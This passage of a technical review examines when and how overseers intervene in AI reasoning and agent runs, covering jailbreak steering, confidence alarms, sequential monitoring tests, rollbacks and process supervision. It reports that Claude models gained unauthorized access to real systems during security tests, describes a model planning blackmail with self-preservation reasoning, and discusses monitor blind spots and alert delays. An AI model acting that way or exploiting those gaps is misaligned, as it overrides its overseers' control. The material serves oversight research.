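which is about three times the gain from the best warning. A rollback may spoil more good runs than a warning does, since it throws away work that was nearly finished, but even with d at 0.6 the gain would be 0.57. The overseer pays for the deleted tokens twice and still has to choose where to cut. The method also works only if the agent has done nothing irreversible since the cut.

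### Steering the first few steps

The best evidence for acting early comes from work on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied six open models that reason about images as well as text. Training in reasoning had made such models easier to jailbreak. In their remedy, a second model scores each reasoning step for safety. If the score is too low, the system rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the original model write the step again.

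The jailbreak success rate against the model LlamaV-o1 fell from 63.33 to 5.74 per cent on one set of jailbreaks, and the rate against R1-Onevision fell from 69.07 to 5.65 per cent on another. Both results imply a recovery rate of at least 0.9, far above the 0.12 in Vasudev and colleagues' pilot. The disruption rate seems to be low, since accuracy on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems, fell only from 65.20 to 65.00 per cent.

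In a further test with three models, Ghosal and colleagues allowed steering only in the first few steps. The attacks' success rate dropped steeply within three steps, often within two, and then levelled off. They conclude that harmful intent forms early and that the rest of the trace elaborates on it.

The test shows that early steering is enough, but it can't show that later steering would fail, because every version with steering let the system intervene from the first step. Measuring the effect of waiting would require versions that allow steering only from a later step, such as the fifth or tenth.

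The content of the intervention mattered as well as its timing. "Wait, think again" left the safety scores below the threshold, much as a bare "wait" did little for failed openings in mathematics. Resampling alone did not help either, since even the best of 20 alternative next steps scored too low on average, but two alternatives were enough once the safety phrase was added. The researchers selected that phrase using examples from the same four benchmarks, so it may work less well against unfamiliar attacks.

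### Waiting for the final answer

For agents that search the web, the evidence favours waiting. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five open models on hard research questions, with up to 80 searches and page visits per run. At every step, the agent stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that it would get the answer right. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure of token uncertainty had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90 per cent of the run they were all still below 0.70.

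The proposed explanation is that the agents kept changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87 per cent of runs contained at least one explicit change of search direction, and the average was 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a search it is about to drop is a poor predictor of whether its final answer will be correct. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 before the last change of direction, but had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared tasks of similar difficulty, so difficulty doesn't fully explain it.

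Halfway through, an alarm triggered by confidence below 80 caught 62 per cent of the failing runs, and 68 per cent of the alarms were right. Random alarms would have been right nearly as often, since 62 per cent of all runs failed. At the end, an alarm triggered by confidence below 90 caught 76 per cent of failures and was right 88 per cent of the time. With equal stakes, by the break-even rule, acting on the halfway alarm is worthwhile only if d is less than about 2.1 times r, while for the final alarm the limit is about 7 times r. In Vasudev and colleagues' pilot, d was 4.7 times r, so an intervention with that ratio would be worthwhile at the end but not halfway.

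They then compared two existing methods. One makes the agent stop and reflect mid-run whenever its confidence drops below 80. The other lets the run finish and, if the final confidence is below 90, starts again and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. With two models on three benchmarks, the second method was more accurate for a similar number of steps.

However, the two methods differ in more than timing. The first adds a reflection to a context that still contains the failed searches, while the second restarts with a clean context and the information that one answer is doubtful. Testing a restart halfway through, or a reflection at the end, would have shown how much of the advantage comes from waiting. The result is better evidence for detecting a problem late and restarting from the beginning than for waiting alone.

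### Stopping now or letting the model finish

An overseer could also end the reasoning and use the answer the model currently has. This improves accuracy only if F_k, the chance that a forced answer is correct, is higher than V_k. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, point out that a monitor trained to predict the final result estimates only V_k, which isn't enough to decide whether to stop. For example, if two traces both have a V_k of 0.5, but F_k is 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second, stopping would raise the chance of a correct answer in the first and lower it in the second.

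In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, continuing to reason from points where a forced answer was already correct lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points compared with stopping there. The test covered 379 such points in the model's MATH-500 traces, chosen without regard to how the traces ended, with four continuations sampled from each. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the right answer, so the losses came from the other 31.

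An ideal rule that used the right answers to stop every trace at its best checkpoint would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one. It would also have saved 39 per cent of the tokens. None of the practical stopping rules in the comparison improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

In another test, Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction at 90 of these points, telling the model that a wrong number was the right answer. The model was right only 32 per cent of the time when forced to answer at once, but 94 per cent of the time when allowed to continue, almost the same as without the insertion. A monitor that judged runs by their current answer would have flagged about two thirds of them, and nearly all of those would have recovered. But models often override text they did not write, so they probably recover less reliably from their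 own errors.

A time limit based on average accuracy can also stop traces that are still improving. Among traces still running after about 2,000 tokens, the average accuracy of forced answers falls as the token count rises, because easy problems finish early and drop out of the average. But when Zhou and colleagues compared the same traces at successive checkpoints between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, they found that those still running improved by a total of 8.5 points in the smaller model and 20.0 in the larger.

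### Why early action works for jailbreaks and not for research

Base rates don't explain why the two sets of tests conflict. Without intervention, 63 and 69 per cent of the jailbreaks in the two headline results succeeded, and 62 per cent of the research runs failed, so an overseer who predicted a bad outcome at the start of every run would have been right about equally often in both sets.

Jailbreak tests and research runs differ partly because they define failure differently. In the jailbreak tests, failure means a harmful answer, so a step that starts planning one is already strong evidence of where the trace is going. The model can also still refuse at any point. A research run fails if its final answer is wrong. A fruitless search halfway through is very weak evidence that this will happen, because the agent can easily drop the search and usually tries something else.

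Early signals seem to be more informative when an agent's actions have lasting effects. Li and colleagues repeated their test with three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Halfway through, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78, and the agents changed direction less often. The researchers' explanation is that a command can alter files and limit what the agent can do next, whereas a web search changes nothing. The two kinds of task differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive, but if it holds, early monitoring is most informative in the settings where waiting is most dangerous.

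Base rates matter when an overseer uses either method outside the tests. The reported figures imply that the halfway alarm flagged roughly 48 per cent of the research runs that went on to succeed, and the final alarm about 17 per cent. If an agent failed only one task in ten, the same rates would make about one in eight halfway alarms correct, and about one in three final alarms. Jailbreaks are presumably much rarer in ordinary use than in a jailbreak benchmark, so most safety alarms would be false too. But a false safety alarm results only in a rewritten step and a three-word phrase, so the overseer can tolerate many of them.

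### Checking the same run many times

An overseer who doesn't know when a run will go wrong has to keep checking, and every check is another chance of a false alarm. If a monitor has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a good run at each check, and its mistakes are independent, 100 checks will interrupt 63 per cent of good runs (1 − 0.99^100). Real mistakes tend to fall on the same few runs, so the total is usually lower. A safe but crude remedy is to divide the acceptable total false-alarm rate by the number of checks. Keeping the total below 5 per cent over 100 checks would then allow a false-alarm rate of only 0.05 per cent per check, and a threshold that strict would miss many failures.

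Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, use a sequential test instead, which adds up evidence across checks. They describe it as a bet. The overseer starts with 1 unit and bets at every step that a warning rule, such as "the agent repeated a command that had failed", will apply. The holdings after step t are

E_t = E_{t−1} × exp(λX_t) / (1 − p_0 + p_0·exp(λ))

where X_t is 1 if the rule applies at step t and 0 if it doesn't, p_0 is how often the rule applies in good runs, and λ is the size of the bet. In a good run, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the bet is a fair game and E_t is a martingale. The overseer intervenes when E_t reaches 1/α, for example 100 when α is 0.01. No more than 1 per cent of good runs can ever reach 100, however often the overseer looks. If more did, and each stopped playing there, the average holdings would exceed the 1 unit that everyone started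 with.

This protection takes time. In a test on coding tasks, Chen and colleagues used a p_0 of 0.78, a λ of about 0.33 and an α of 0.01. Each step with a warning multiplied the evidence by about 1.07, and each step without one multiplied it by about 0.77. One step without a warning therefore cancelled about four warnings, and even with a warning at every step, the evidence took 73 steps to reach 100.

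On 120 test tasks, the method stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, and used 34 per cent fewer tokens. The false-alarm rate of 13.6 per cent is far above 1 per cent, partly because the 1 per cent limit covers only the betting. The method separately allows up to a tenth of the good runs in training to have unusually frequent warnings. With only 22 successful runs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 35 per cent.

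A monitor that accumulates evidence of trouble has to be able to lower its score when a step shows no sign of trouble. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tested a monitor that added up signs of frustration in a coding agent's actions. In all five runs the score climbed to its maximum, and the alarms based on it went off on 39 to 83 per cent of actions. Modgil first attributed this to the agents, which seemed never to recover from difficulty. A later erratum traced it to the monitor, which had no way to register recovery.

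### Labelling the step where a run goes wrong

Some false alarms come from how researchers train monitors. The usual method labels every step of a failed run as failing, including sound early steps that also occur in successful runs. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to look in each failed run for the first serious error that the agent never corrected and that contributed to the failure. They labelled every step before that error as on track.

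One experiment compared monitors that differed only in whether they were trained on labels for final outcomes or for key steps. It used runs by five models on two sets of website tasks. With the alarm threshold at 0.5, monitors trained on final outcomes stopped 87 to 93 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded, while those trained on key steps stopped about 28 per cent.

The fixed threshold may make the improvement look larger than it is. Key-step labels mark fewer steps as failing, which lowers a monitor's scores, and raising the other monitors' thresholds would also have reduced their false stops. The results are more modest when the rate of false stops is fixed. At a 5 per cent rate, the best key-step monitor that used only the visible record of a run caught 24 per cent of failures on one benchmark and 23 per cent on the other. At 20 per cent, the best caught about 44 per cent on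 both. A failure counted as caught only if the monitor stopped the run at or after the key step and before the run ended by itself.

A monitor trained on outcomes estimates the probability that the run will fail. For an agent that fails most of its tasks, the correct estimate is above 0.5 before the agent has done anything, so a threshold of 0.5 will stop nearly every run. A monitor trained on key steps estimates the probability that the run has already gone wrong, which is more useful for deciding when to step in because it identifies when something changed. Pan and colleagues note that the agent might still have recovered from a key step if the run had gone differently.

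The model's labels were reasonably consistent with human judgement. On 150 runs, 80 per cent of the key steps it chose were within one step of the human choice. But the model and the people both saw the whole run, including how it ended, while an overseer has to choose when to step in without knowing the ending.

### Whether people agree on the moment

Modgil asked three people to review a coding agent's 56-action run and mark where someone should have intervened. All three had the same written instructions to treat interventions as the exception. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. All three never flagged the same action, and only six actions were flagged by two people. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.047.

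The number is very uncertain because it comes from one run and three annotators. The instructions were evidently hard to follow as well, since one annotator flagged 53 of the 56 actions on a first attempt and had to start again. The agent also fixed the bug in the end, so by the break-even rule it needed no rescue, and interrupting it at any of the flagged actions could only have saved time or done damage. People may agree more on runs with an obvious turning point, as Merrill and Srivastava's crowd workers did when a single sentence had tipped a trace into deception.

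Language models were no more consistent in judging the same run. GPT-5.4-mini flagged no actions. GPT-5.4 flagged almost none when given only the three preceding thoughts, but flagged between 14 and 32 per cent when given the whole run so far, depending on the kind of intervention. Claude flagged 6 actions on one occasion and 13 on another with identical settings.

One source of disagreement may be that readers look at different things. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, gave nine experienced users of reasoning models a trace with errors in it and asked them to find the errors and their causes. Some began with the model's plan, some looked for key assumptions or results, and one watched for repetition. Several found the trace too long, and four could not connect its conclusions to its premises, a task that is harder when a model revises earlier claims. The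 study surveyed opinions, so it doesn't show how many errors the readers missed. But an overseer who has to decide within minutes, while the trace is still growing, is unlikely to find the task easier.

A monitor trained to copy one person's choice of when to step in would learn that person's habits along with anything useful. The measured results of intervening, which Zhang and colleagues used, are a better training target.

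### When laboratories' monitors act

In 2026, two laboratories described when they step in, and both do so at more than one point. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

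That check happens at the deadline itself, so it needs a classifier fast enough to run before each command and stakes high enough to justify ending a test over a false alarm. Anthropic describes offline monitoring, which reviews the record afterwards, for most other internal use of its agents. This can't prevent an irreversible action, but it can lead the company to fix the cause. The company also asks outside organizations that test its less restricted models to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

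OpenAI's monitoring system acts during the run, but with a delay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it covers all use of the company's model Astra. Classifiers monitor the model's internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in that time. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in half an hour, so the alert may come too late unless something else holds back risky actions. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model it monitors.

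## Where to cut a trace and how to continue it

An overseer who steps in must also decide how much of the trace to keep and how the model should continue from there. In the invented example of a late alarm, rolling back to a sound early step was worth about three times as much as the best warning, but that calculation assumed the overseer knew where the sound part ended, which someone has to work out in a real trace.

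### Cutting before the first wrong commitment

*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* describes a system that tries to find the "trap" in a trace, which is the earliest paragraph with a wrong commitment, such as a false assumption or an unjustified leap, that restricts the reasoning after it. Minor arithmetic slips don't count. The researchers collected 6,000 traces by four models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, on 1,500 hard mathematics problems, and divided each trace into paragraphs. A language model that had the right answer then labelled the trap in each trace. Two people checked 100 of the labels, with 93 per cent agreement.

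In one geometry problem, a point P lies inside a triangle ABC, and the angles ABP and ACP are equal. The model concluded that all four points must lie on one circle. It then noticed that this is impossible for a point inside the triangle, but instead of dropping the claim, it decided that the problem was flawed and gave a wrong answer. When the system cut the trace just before the claim about the circle, the model took a different approach and solved the problem.

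The researchers next estimated how often a trapped trace recovers without a rollback. They cut each trace at later paragraphs where the model questions or checks its wrong commitment, adding random later points if there were too few of these. They drew 36 continuations per trace and counted the correct ones. The resulting "escape probability" is an average of V_k over points after the error, with the error still in the text.

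They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict both the position of the trap and the escape probability from an unfinished trace. The system's response depends on the predicted escape probability:

- at 0.6 or above, it leaves the trace alone;
- between 0.1 and 0.6, it cuts just before the trap and resamples at the ordinary temperature;
- at 0.1 or below, it makes the same cut but restarts more forcefully, with a higher temperature or an added request to rethink the problem from scratch.

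The researchers compared three choices of where to cut a trace and measured how many of the restarted traces reached the right answer.

| Model size | Cut before the trap | Cut at a later self-check | Cut at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| 20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Removing the error worked best for all three models. For the 20B model, it worked more than twice as well as resuming from a point where the model was already doubting its work. However, some of this advantage would come from any earlier cut, because V_k tends to fall along a failed trace. The comparison also lacks a cut at the beginning. If fresh attempts at these problems also succeed about 17 per cent of the time, keeping the text before the trap saves tokens but doesn't make a right answer more likely.

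### How much the trap labels show

On a selected set of hard problems, the study classed 89 per cent of 484 failures as traps. The share was 93 per cent for the smallest model and 80 per cent for the largest. Of the traps, 44.4 per cent occurred in the first fifth of the trace, more than twice the share an even spread would give.

The 89 per cent figure depends heavily on how a trap is defined. A trace that ends in a wrong answer will usually contain a wrong step that the model never corrected. The labelling model also had the right answer and was told to identify exactly one trap, though it could return none. The figure shows that most failures have a visible cause in the text, but not how firmly the model is stuck. The 36 continuations measure that. Early traps were easier to escape, with escape rates of 16 to 20 per cent in the first fifth of the trace and 10 to 11 per cent in the last.

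An appendix to *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* gives a trap rate of 100 per cent for problems that all four models failed. This figure is uninformative because the researchers had already removed every failed trace without a trap from that dataset.

The complete system raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 1.7 points for the 4B model, 4.6 for the 8B model and 1.5 for the 20B model, but lowered it by 1.4 points for the 120B model. The researchers say accuracy fell because the largest model falls into fewer traps and its reasoning is harder to monitor. When the small diagnostic model misjudges where a trap is, the system discards work that was nearly right. Most of these changes are small enough to be noise, since four of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. The system also used 31 per cent more tokens than the ordinary attempts it was compared with.

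Other tests compared how much it helped to find the error and how much it helped to know when to leave a trace alone. On four of the benchmarks, the 20B model averaged about 71.5 per cent without the system and 73.9 per cent with it. Cutting every trace a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through gave 72.6 to 73.1 per cent. Cutting at every predicted trap, whatever the escape probability, gave 69.1 per cent, which is worse than doing nothing. For this model, knowing which traces to leave alone mattered more than knowing where to cut. Knowing where to cut mattered more for the 4B model, where the system beat a fixed cut by at least 2.3 points and cutting at every predicted trap by 1.5.

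### Text that the model might have written itself

After choosing where to cut, the overseer can resample or add a sentence to steer what follows. Macar and colleagues tested such sentences in the blackmail scenario and in one where a model may report misconduct to others. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, mentioned consequences or suggested an alternative. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's traces or the same model's traces in a different context.

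All three kinds had almost no effect on the final decision. The researchers then had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning. These on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing entirely.

A model's later tokens depend only on the text, so a handwritten sentence can affect them differently from one the model wrote only if the wording differs. The examples suggest that the model's own sentences are more specific to their context. "However, that's speculative" refers to a particular guess, that one character might have another's passcode, while a handwritten sentence such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" would fit almost anywhere.

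Off-policy sentences often changed what the model wrote next. In the blackmail scenario, the model shifted its plan right after 62 to 65 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent of the on-policy ones. The two kinds of sentence differed far more in their effects on the final decision, so many of the early shifts must have faded or led to the same outcome by another route. In one trace, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" moved the model from a plan involving a passcode to one that exploited a man's affair. An overseer who adds a warning and reads only the next few lines could easily conclude that it worked, even if the final decision stays the same.

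On-policy steering can supply a sentence only if the model would sometimes write it at that point, and rare sentences take many draws to find. If the model would raise an ethical concern there in 2% of draws, finding one takes 50 draws on average.

The pattern also differs in mathematics, where the model ignored 9 per cent of the handwritten sentences and 32 per cent of the resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context than a change of strategy does.

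Training can make a model more responsive to outside feedback. In *Beyond Model Scaling*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) pause a model whenever it writes a word such as "wait". A person or a second model then judges whether the reasoning is sound and complete, and inserts feedback between special tags. They train the model with reinforcement learning to act on this feedback. With an 8,000-token limit, their method scored 7.19 points higher on AIME 2024 than the reasoning model QwQ-32B and used 81 per cent less reasoning. QwQ-32B normally writes much more than the limit allows, which handicaps it severely, so the result is better evidence that the method is efficient than that it can rescue failing traces.

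*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) trains a model to continue after a rollback. The system deletes the failed branch but leaves a short note giving the reason for the failure, the branch's first step and the step where it went wrong. Because the model never writes such notes, the researchers insert artificial ones during training. Without that training, a note may not be worth adding. In tests by Feng and colleagues, replacing an abandoned branch with a summary never did better than deleting it.

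### Ideas that come back after deletion

If an overseer deletes "So the average speed is the mean of 20 and 30", the model may still write "Averaging the two speeds" a few lines later. Macar and colleagues measure this as resilience, the number of removals needed before an idea stops reappearing. After each removal, they search the resampled text for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one and, if the match is close enough, delete that too.

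In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation lasted only about one to four rounds of removal. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email the man and threaten to expose him, were harder to remove. A simpler test that removed each sentence only once missed the plans' greater effect and made every type of sentence look about equally important, as you would expect if the important ideas kept coming back.

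High resilience suggests that an idea's cause comes before the cut. The emails about the affair are in the prompt, so the model can work out the same threat again from almost any point. An overseer could reject each new version as it appears, cut earlier, or remove the information that suggests the plan. Resilience scores are rough because they depend on how similar two sentences must be to count as the same idea. Resampling takes too much compute for live monitoring, so an overseer would more likely use it beforehand to learn which ideas tend to return.

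### When another draw cannot help

Resampling works only if some continuations succeed. The chance that at least one of N continuations is correct is

1 − (1 − V_k)^N

The chance that at least one of ten continuations succeeds is 89 per cent if V_k is 0.2 and about 10 per cent if V_k is 0.01. If V_k is low but V_0 is reasonable, the prefix is the problem, and cutting it should help. If both are close to zero, as on ProRL's locked problems, continuations will almost always fail wherever the trace is cut. The overseer then has to change the prompt, the model or how the model picks tokens.

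Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, tried to separate unlucky failures from structural ones that resist resampling. They studied 1,423 cases in which a model with at most about 4 billion parameters had failed a problem at least once in ten attempts. In 43 per cent, trying again was enough. In 37.1 per cent, a retry failed at least half the time and some other intervention did at least 5 points better. In the remaining 20 per cent, nothing they tried worked.

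Most of the other interventions blended the model with its ancestor, the version from before its reasoning training. Suppose the trained model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.3, while the ancestor gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Resampling leaves the wrong token as the favourite at any temperature. Islah and colleagues' blend gives the trained model a weight of 0.7 and the ancestor 0.3, so the odds in favour of the right token become

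(0.3/0.7)^0.7 × (0.9/0.1)^0.3 ≈ 1.07

The right token is now slightly more likely than the wrong one. This requires access to both models' probabilities, which an outside overseer rarely has.

The researchers also wrote a rule that picks an intervention from the pattern of token probabilities in the failed traces, without reading the words. On the 37.1 per cent of cases where another intervention beat retrying, the rule raised the success rate from 16.3 to 28.5 per cent. On the rest, it lowered the rate by 7.2 points, and the two effects cancelled out. Some of the gain comes from how those cases were picked, because with about ten attempts per intervention, a single lucky success can clear the 5-point margin. An overseer also can't identify these cases without first trying the interventions. The breakdown of cases is therefore more useful than the rule, since it shows that retrying, the usual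 response, was sufficient for fewer than half of the failures.

A rollback also needs correct steps before the error to return to. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, examined 1,068 failures by Llama-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, on school mathematics problems. Only 32.9 per cent contained a false equation, and in about half of those it was in the first step. By this count, at most about 16 per cent of the failures had a correct prefix to preserve. In a typical failure without a false equation, the model does the arithmetic correctly but chooses the wrong operation at the start. For example, when someone eats 3 of the 16 eggs her ducks lay, the model begins by multiplying 3 by 16.

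The true share could be higher than 16 per cent, because a trace can start well and then adopt a wrong plan without stating a false equation. In the cyclist trace, for example, the mean of 20 and 30 is indeed 25, so the trace would count as having nothing to keep, even though its first sentence is sound.

Even so, retries did little to help this model. Of the answers that a detector flagged, they corrected 12.3 per cent of the wrong ones and spoiled 74.6 per cent of the right ones. Hegde estimates that a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have raised accuracy by only about 5 points, and that doubling the share of wrong answers that a retry corrects would have helped just as much. A stronger model's errors may well be more local and easier to repair, and Hegde warns against assuming that these rates carry over.

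### What each option keeps, costs and risks

| Option | What it keeps | What it costs | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append text | The whole trace | A few tokens, plus the model's response to them | The error stays in the context; the model ignores the text |
| Roll back | Everything before the cut | The deleted tokens and the search for a cut | A late cut keeps the error; a needless cut discards sound work |
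| Restart | The prompt | All the tokens written so far | A good start is lost; a bad prompt or a misconception causes the same failure |
| Run in parallel and select | Every attempt | A full attempt for each trace | All attempts share an error; the selector picks a wrong answer |

Appending a phrase takes the least work, but the same phrase can help one trace and harm another. In *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) inserted phrases at fixed intervals to move the reasoning along, which shortened traces on easy problems but lowered accuracy on hard ones. Their alternative generates several possible next steps when the model is uncertain, including some that begin with an inserted phrase and one that is the model's own. It then chooses among them using a score based on the model's probabilities and internal activity. On mathematics and science benchmarks, this cut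 traces to 40 to 50 per cent of their usual length with similar or better accuracy. Because the model's own step is always a candidate, the method can reject an unsuitable phrase.

Rolling back a correct trace can be nearly harmless. *FoE* (2026) cut correct traces at points between 10 and 80 per cent of their length and drew 100 continuations from each cut. Fewer than 1 per cent of continuations went wrong when the trace was the model's first solution, but many more did when it was a later one. Those first solutions must mostly belong to problems that the model almost always solves, since over 99 per cent of continuations succeeded even from the 10 per cent cut. A needless rollback is riskier on the problems where an overseer is likely to consider one.

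For agents, a rollback can be a good compromise between restarting and carrying on. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three responses to a failed tool call: restarting the task, repeating only the interrupted turn, or carrying on with the error message in the context. After early failures, repeating the turn used 22.5 per cent less energy per completed goal than carrying on, and about as much as restarting. After late failures, it used 20.2 per cent less than restarting and about as much as carrying on. However, a failed tool call shows exactly where the trouble began, while the start of a mistake in reasoning is usually harder to locate.

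Choosing between continuing and restarting is harder when a trace is unfinished and nothing is obviously wrong with it. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, studied this choice with four recent models on 57 olympiad-level proof problems. They divided each run into blocks of 200,000 tokens and separated finding an approach from carrying it out:

s(K) = Σ p(k) · ε(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K

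Here s(K) is the chance of a complete proof within K blocks, p(k) is the chance that the model first finds a workable approach in block k, and ε(j) is the chance that it completes the proof within j blocks, including the block where it found the approach.

Suppose a model that has not yet found an approach to a proof has a 20 per cent chance of finding one in each block. If it always finishes the proof in the same block, an unfinished trace contains nothing useful, and continuing and restarting both have a 20 per cent chance of success in the next block. If the proof always takes a second block, a fresh attempt can't succeed within one block, but an attempt still unfinished after two blocks has a 20 per cent chance of success in the third, because it may have found the approach in the second.

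GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were close to the first case. Given a sketch of the approach, GPT-5.5 completed the proof within one block in 162 of 171 runs. Without a sketch, both models solved about as many problems in one long run per problem as in separate attempts using the same total number of tokens. This suggests that the failed work in the long runs did little harm on average, perhaps because the models alternated between criticizing and revising their proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 more often needed extra blocks to carry out an approach, which favours continuing. Deciding whether to continue or restart separately for each problem and point in the run did slightly better on average than always continuing or always restarting.

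These results also fit Bulut's finding that a restart usually loses tokens but seldom loses an answer that couldn't be reached otherwise. But Hasan and colleagues counted a set of parallel attempts as successful if any one of them was correct. An overseer gets that benefit only by reliably recognizing the correct attempt. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, a model trained to score reasoning steps chose one of four attempts. Compared with the average attempt, this raised accuracy by 1.1 and 1.5 points for the two smaller models and lowered it slightly for the two larger ones. Parallel attempts can also share summaries, as in *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, but an error in one summary can then spread to the other attempts.

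If an agent has already acted, deleting text is only part of a rollback. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) repairs an agent's records by tracing which steps depended on a faulty memory and rerunning only those that matter for the answer. It can't undo an irreversible effect outside the agent, and repeating an action safely requires a system that can be reset or a second action that compensates for the first. The agent also needs to know what it has already done. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) returns an agent to an earlier state with a written lesson about what went wrong. If the deleted steps included sending an email, the lesson should mention the email, or the agent may send it again.

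## Training models on their intermediate steps

Rolling back or restarting a trace leaves the model unchanged, so it may make the same mistake on the next problem. Training can change the model, but ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer. A sound step in a failed trace therefore gets the same penalty as the error that ruined it. Process supervision also evaluates the intermediate steps, often using a process reward model trained to score each one. Its developers first have to decide what the score should measure.

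### Correctness, value and progress

A step can be labelled by its correctness, meaning whether it is true and follows from what came before. It can be labelled by its value, V_k, or by its progress, V_k − V_{k−1}, which is the change in the chance of success that the step brings about. Suppose another model attempts the cyclist problem and writes this trace:

| k | Step just written | Correct? | Value V_k | Progress |
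|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing yet) | | 0.60 | |
| 1 | "The road is equally long both ways." | Yes | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 2 | "So the average speed is the mean of 20 and 30." | No | 0.20 | −0.42 |
| 3 | "But the slower leg takes longer, so that may be too high." | Yes | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| 4 | "Still, the legs are equally long, so it is 25 km/h." | No | 0.05 | −0.30 |

Many datasets label correctness only up to the first error. They would mark step 2 as wrong and leave the later steps unlabeled, so a model trained on the labels learns nothing from the partial repair in step 3 or the relapse in step 4. Progress labels give the repair +0.15 and the relapse −0.30.

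Value labels also cover every step, but they depend on both the quality of a step and the state of the trace before it. Step 3 gets 0.35 and step 1 gets 0.62, although step 3 helped far more. Progress, the change in value a step produces, removes the effect of the earlier state. It also averages zero over the model's own next steps, by the martingale property, so padding a trace adds no reward on average.

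Progress is a noisy measure because it is the difference between two estimates. With eight continuations at each cut, the standard error of step 3's +0.15 is about 0.22, too large to tell whether the step repaired an earlier mistake or made another. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 155 continuations at each cut.

### Where the labels came from

Human labellers produced the first large set of step labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), marking 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as correct, wrong or neutral. Because this was expensive, researchers turned to generating labels by sampling. Two methods from 2024, Math-Shepherd and MiPS, had a model finish the solution several times from every step. MiPS used the share of continuations that reached the correct answer as the label, while Math-Shepherd counted a step as correct if any continuation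 did.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, use a binary search to find the first error in a failed solution with fewer tests. The first test generates continuations from the solution's midpoint. If any of them succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first half. The method keeps halving the remaining steps in this way, so a 100-step solution needs about seven tests instead of 100. This helped them collect 1.5 million labels without human annotators.

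*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argued for progress labels, which credit a step for raising the chance of success even if the trace later fails. It also found that the choice of model matters for the continuations used to estimate that chance. Rewarding final answers already credits each step, on average, with its progress under the model being trained, so adding that progress as a separate reward changes nothing.

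They therefore measured progress under a different model, called the prover. A very strong prover is no use, because it can solve the problem from almost any step and its success rate hardly changes. A very weak one fails from every step. The best provers fall in between, and can be weaker than the model in training. With progress labels from such provers, reinforcement learning needed five to six times fewer samples than with outcome rewards alone, and accuracy was more than 6 per cent higher.

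### Why binary search needs a single turning point

A binary search finds the first error only if every prefix before it tests as good and every prefix after it as bad. The cyclist trace doesn't meet this condition, because its value recovers after it is lost. If a prefix counts as good when V_k is at least 0.3, steps 1 and 3 pass while steps 2 and 4 fail. A search that tested step 3 first would treat everything up to that step as sound and return step 4 as the first error.

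Requiring only one success avoids this problem in theory. If the same model writes the trace and the continuations, a prefix with a V_k of exactly zero can't be followed by one with a higher value. But the search finds the point where recovery became impossible, which may come long after the first error. With eight continuations per test, those from step 2 of the cyclist trace would include at least one success 83 per cent of the time. The search would pick step 4 in about 81 per cent of cases and step 2, the real first error, in only 17 per cent.

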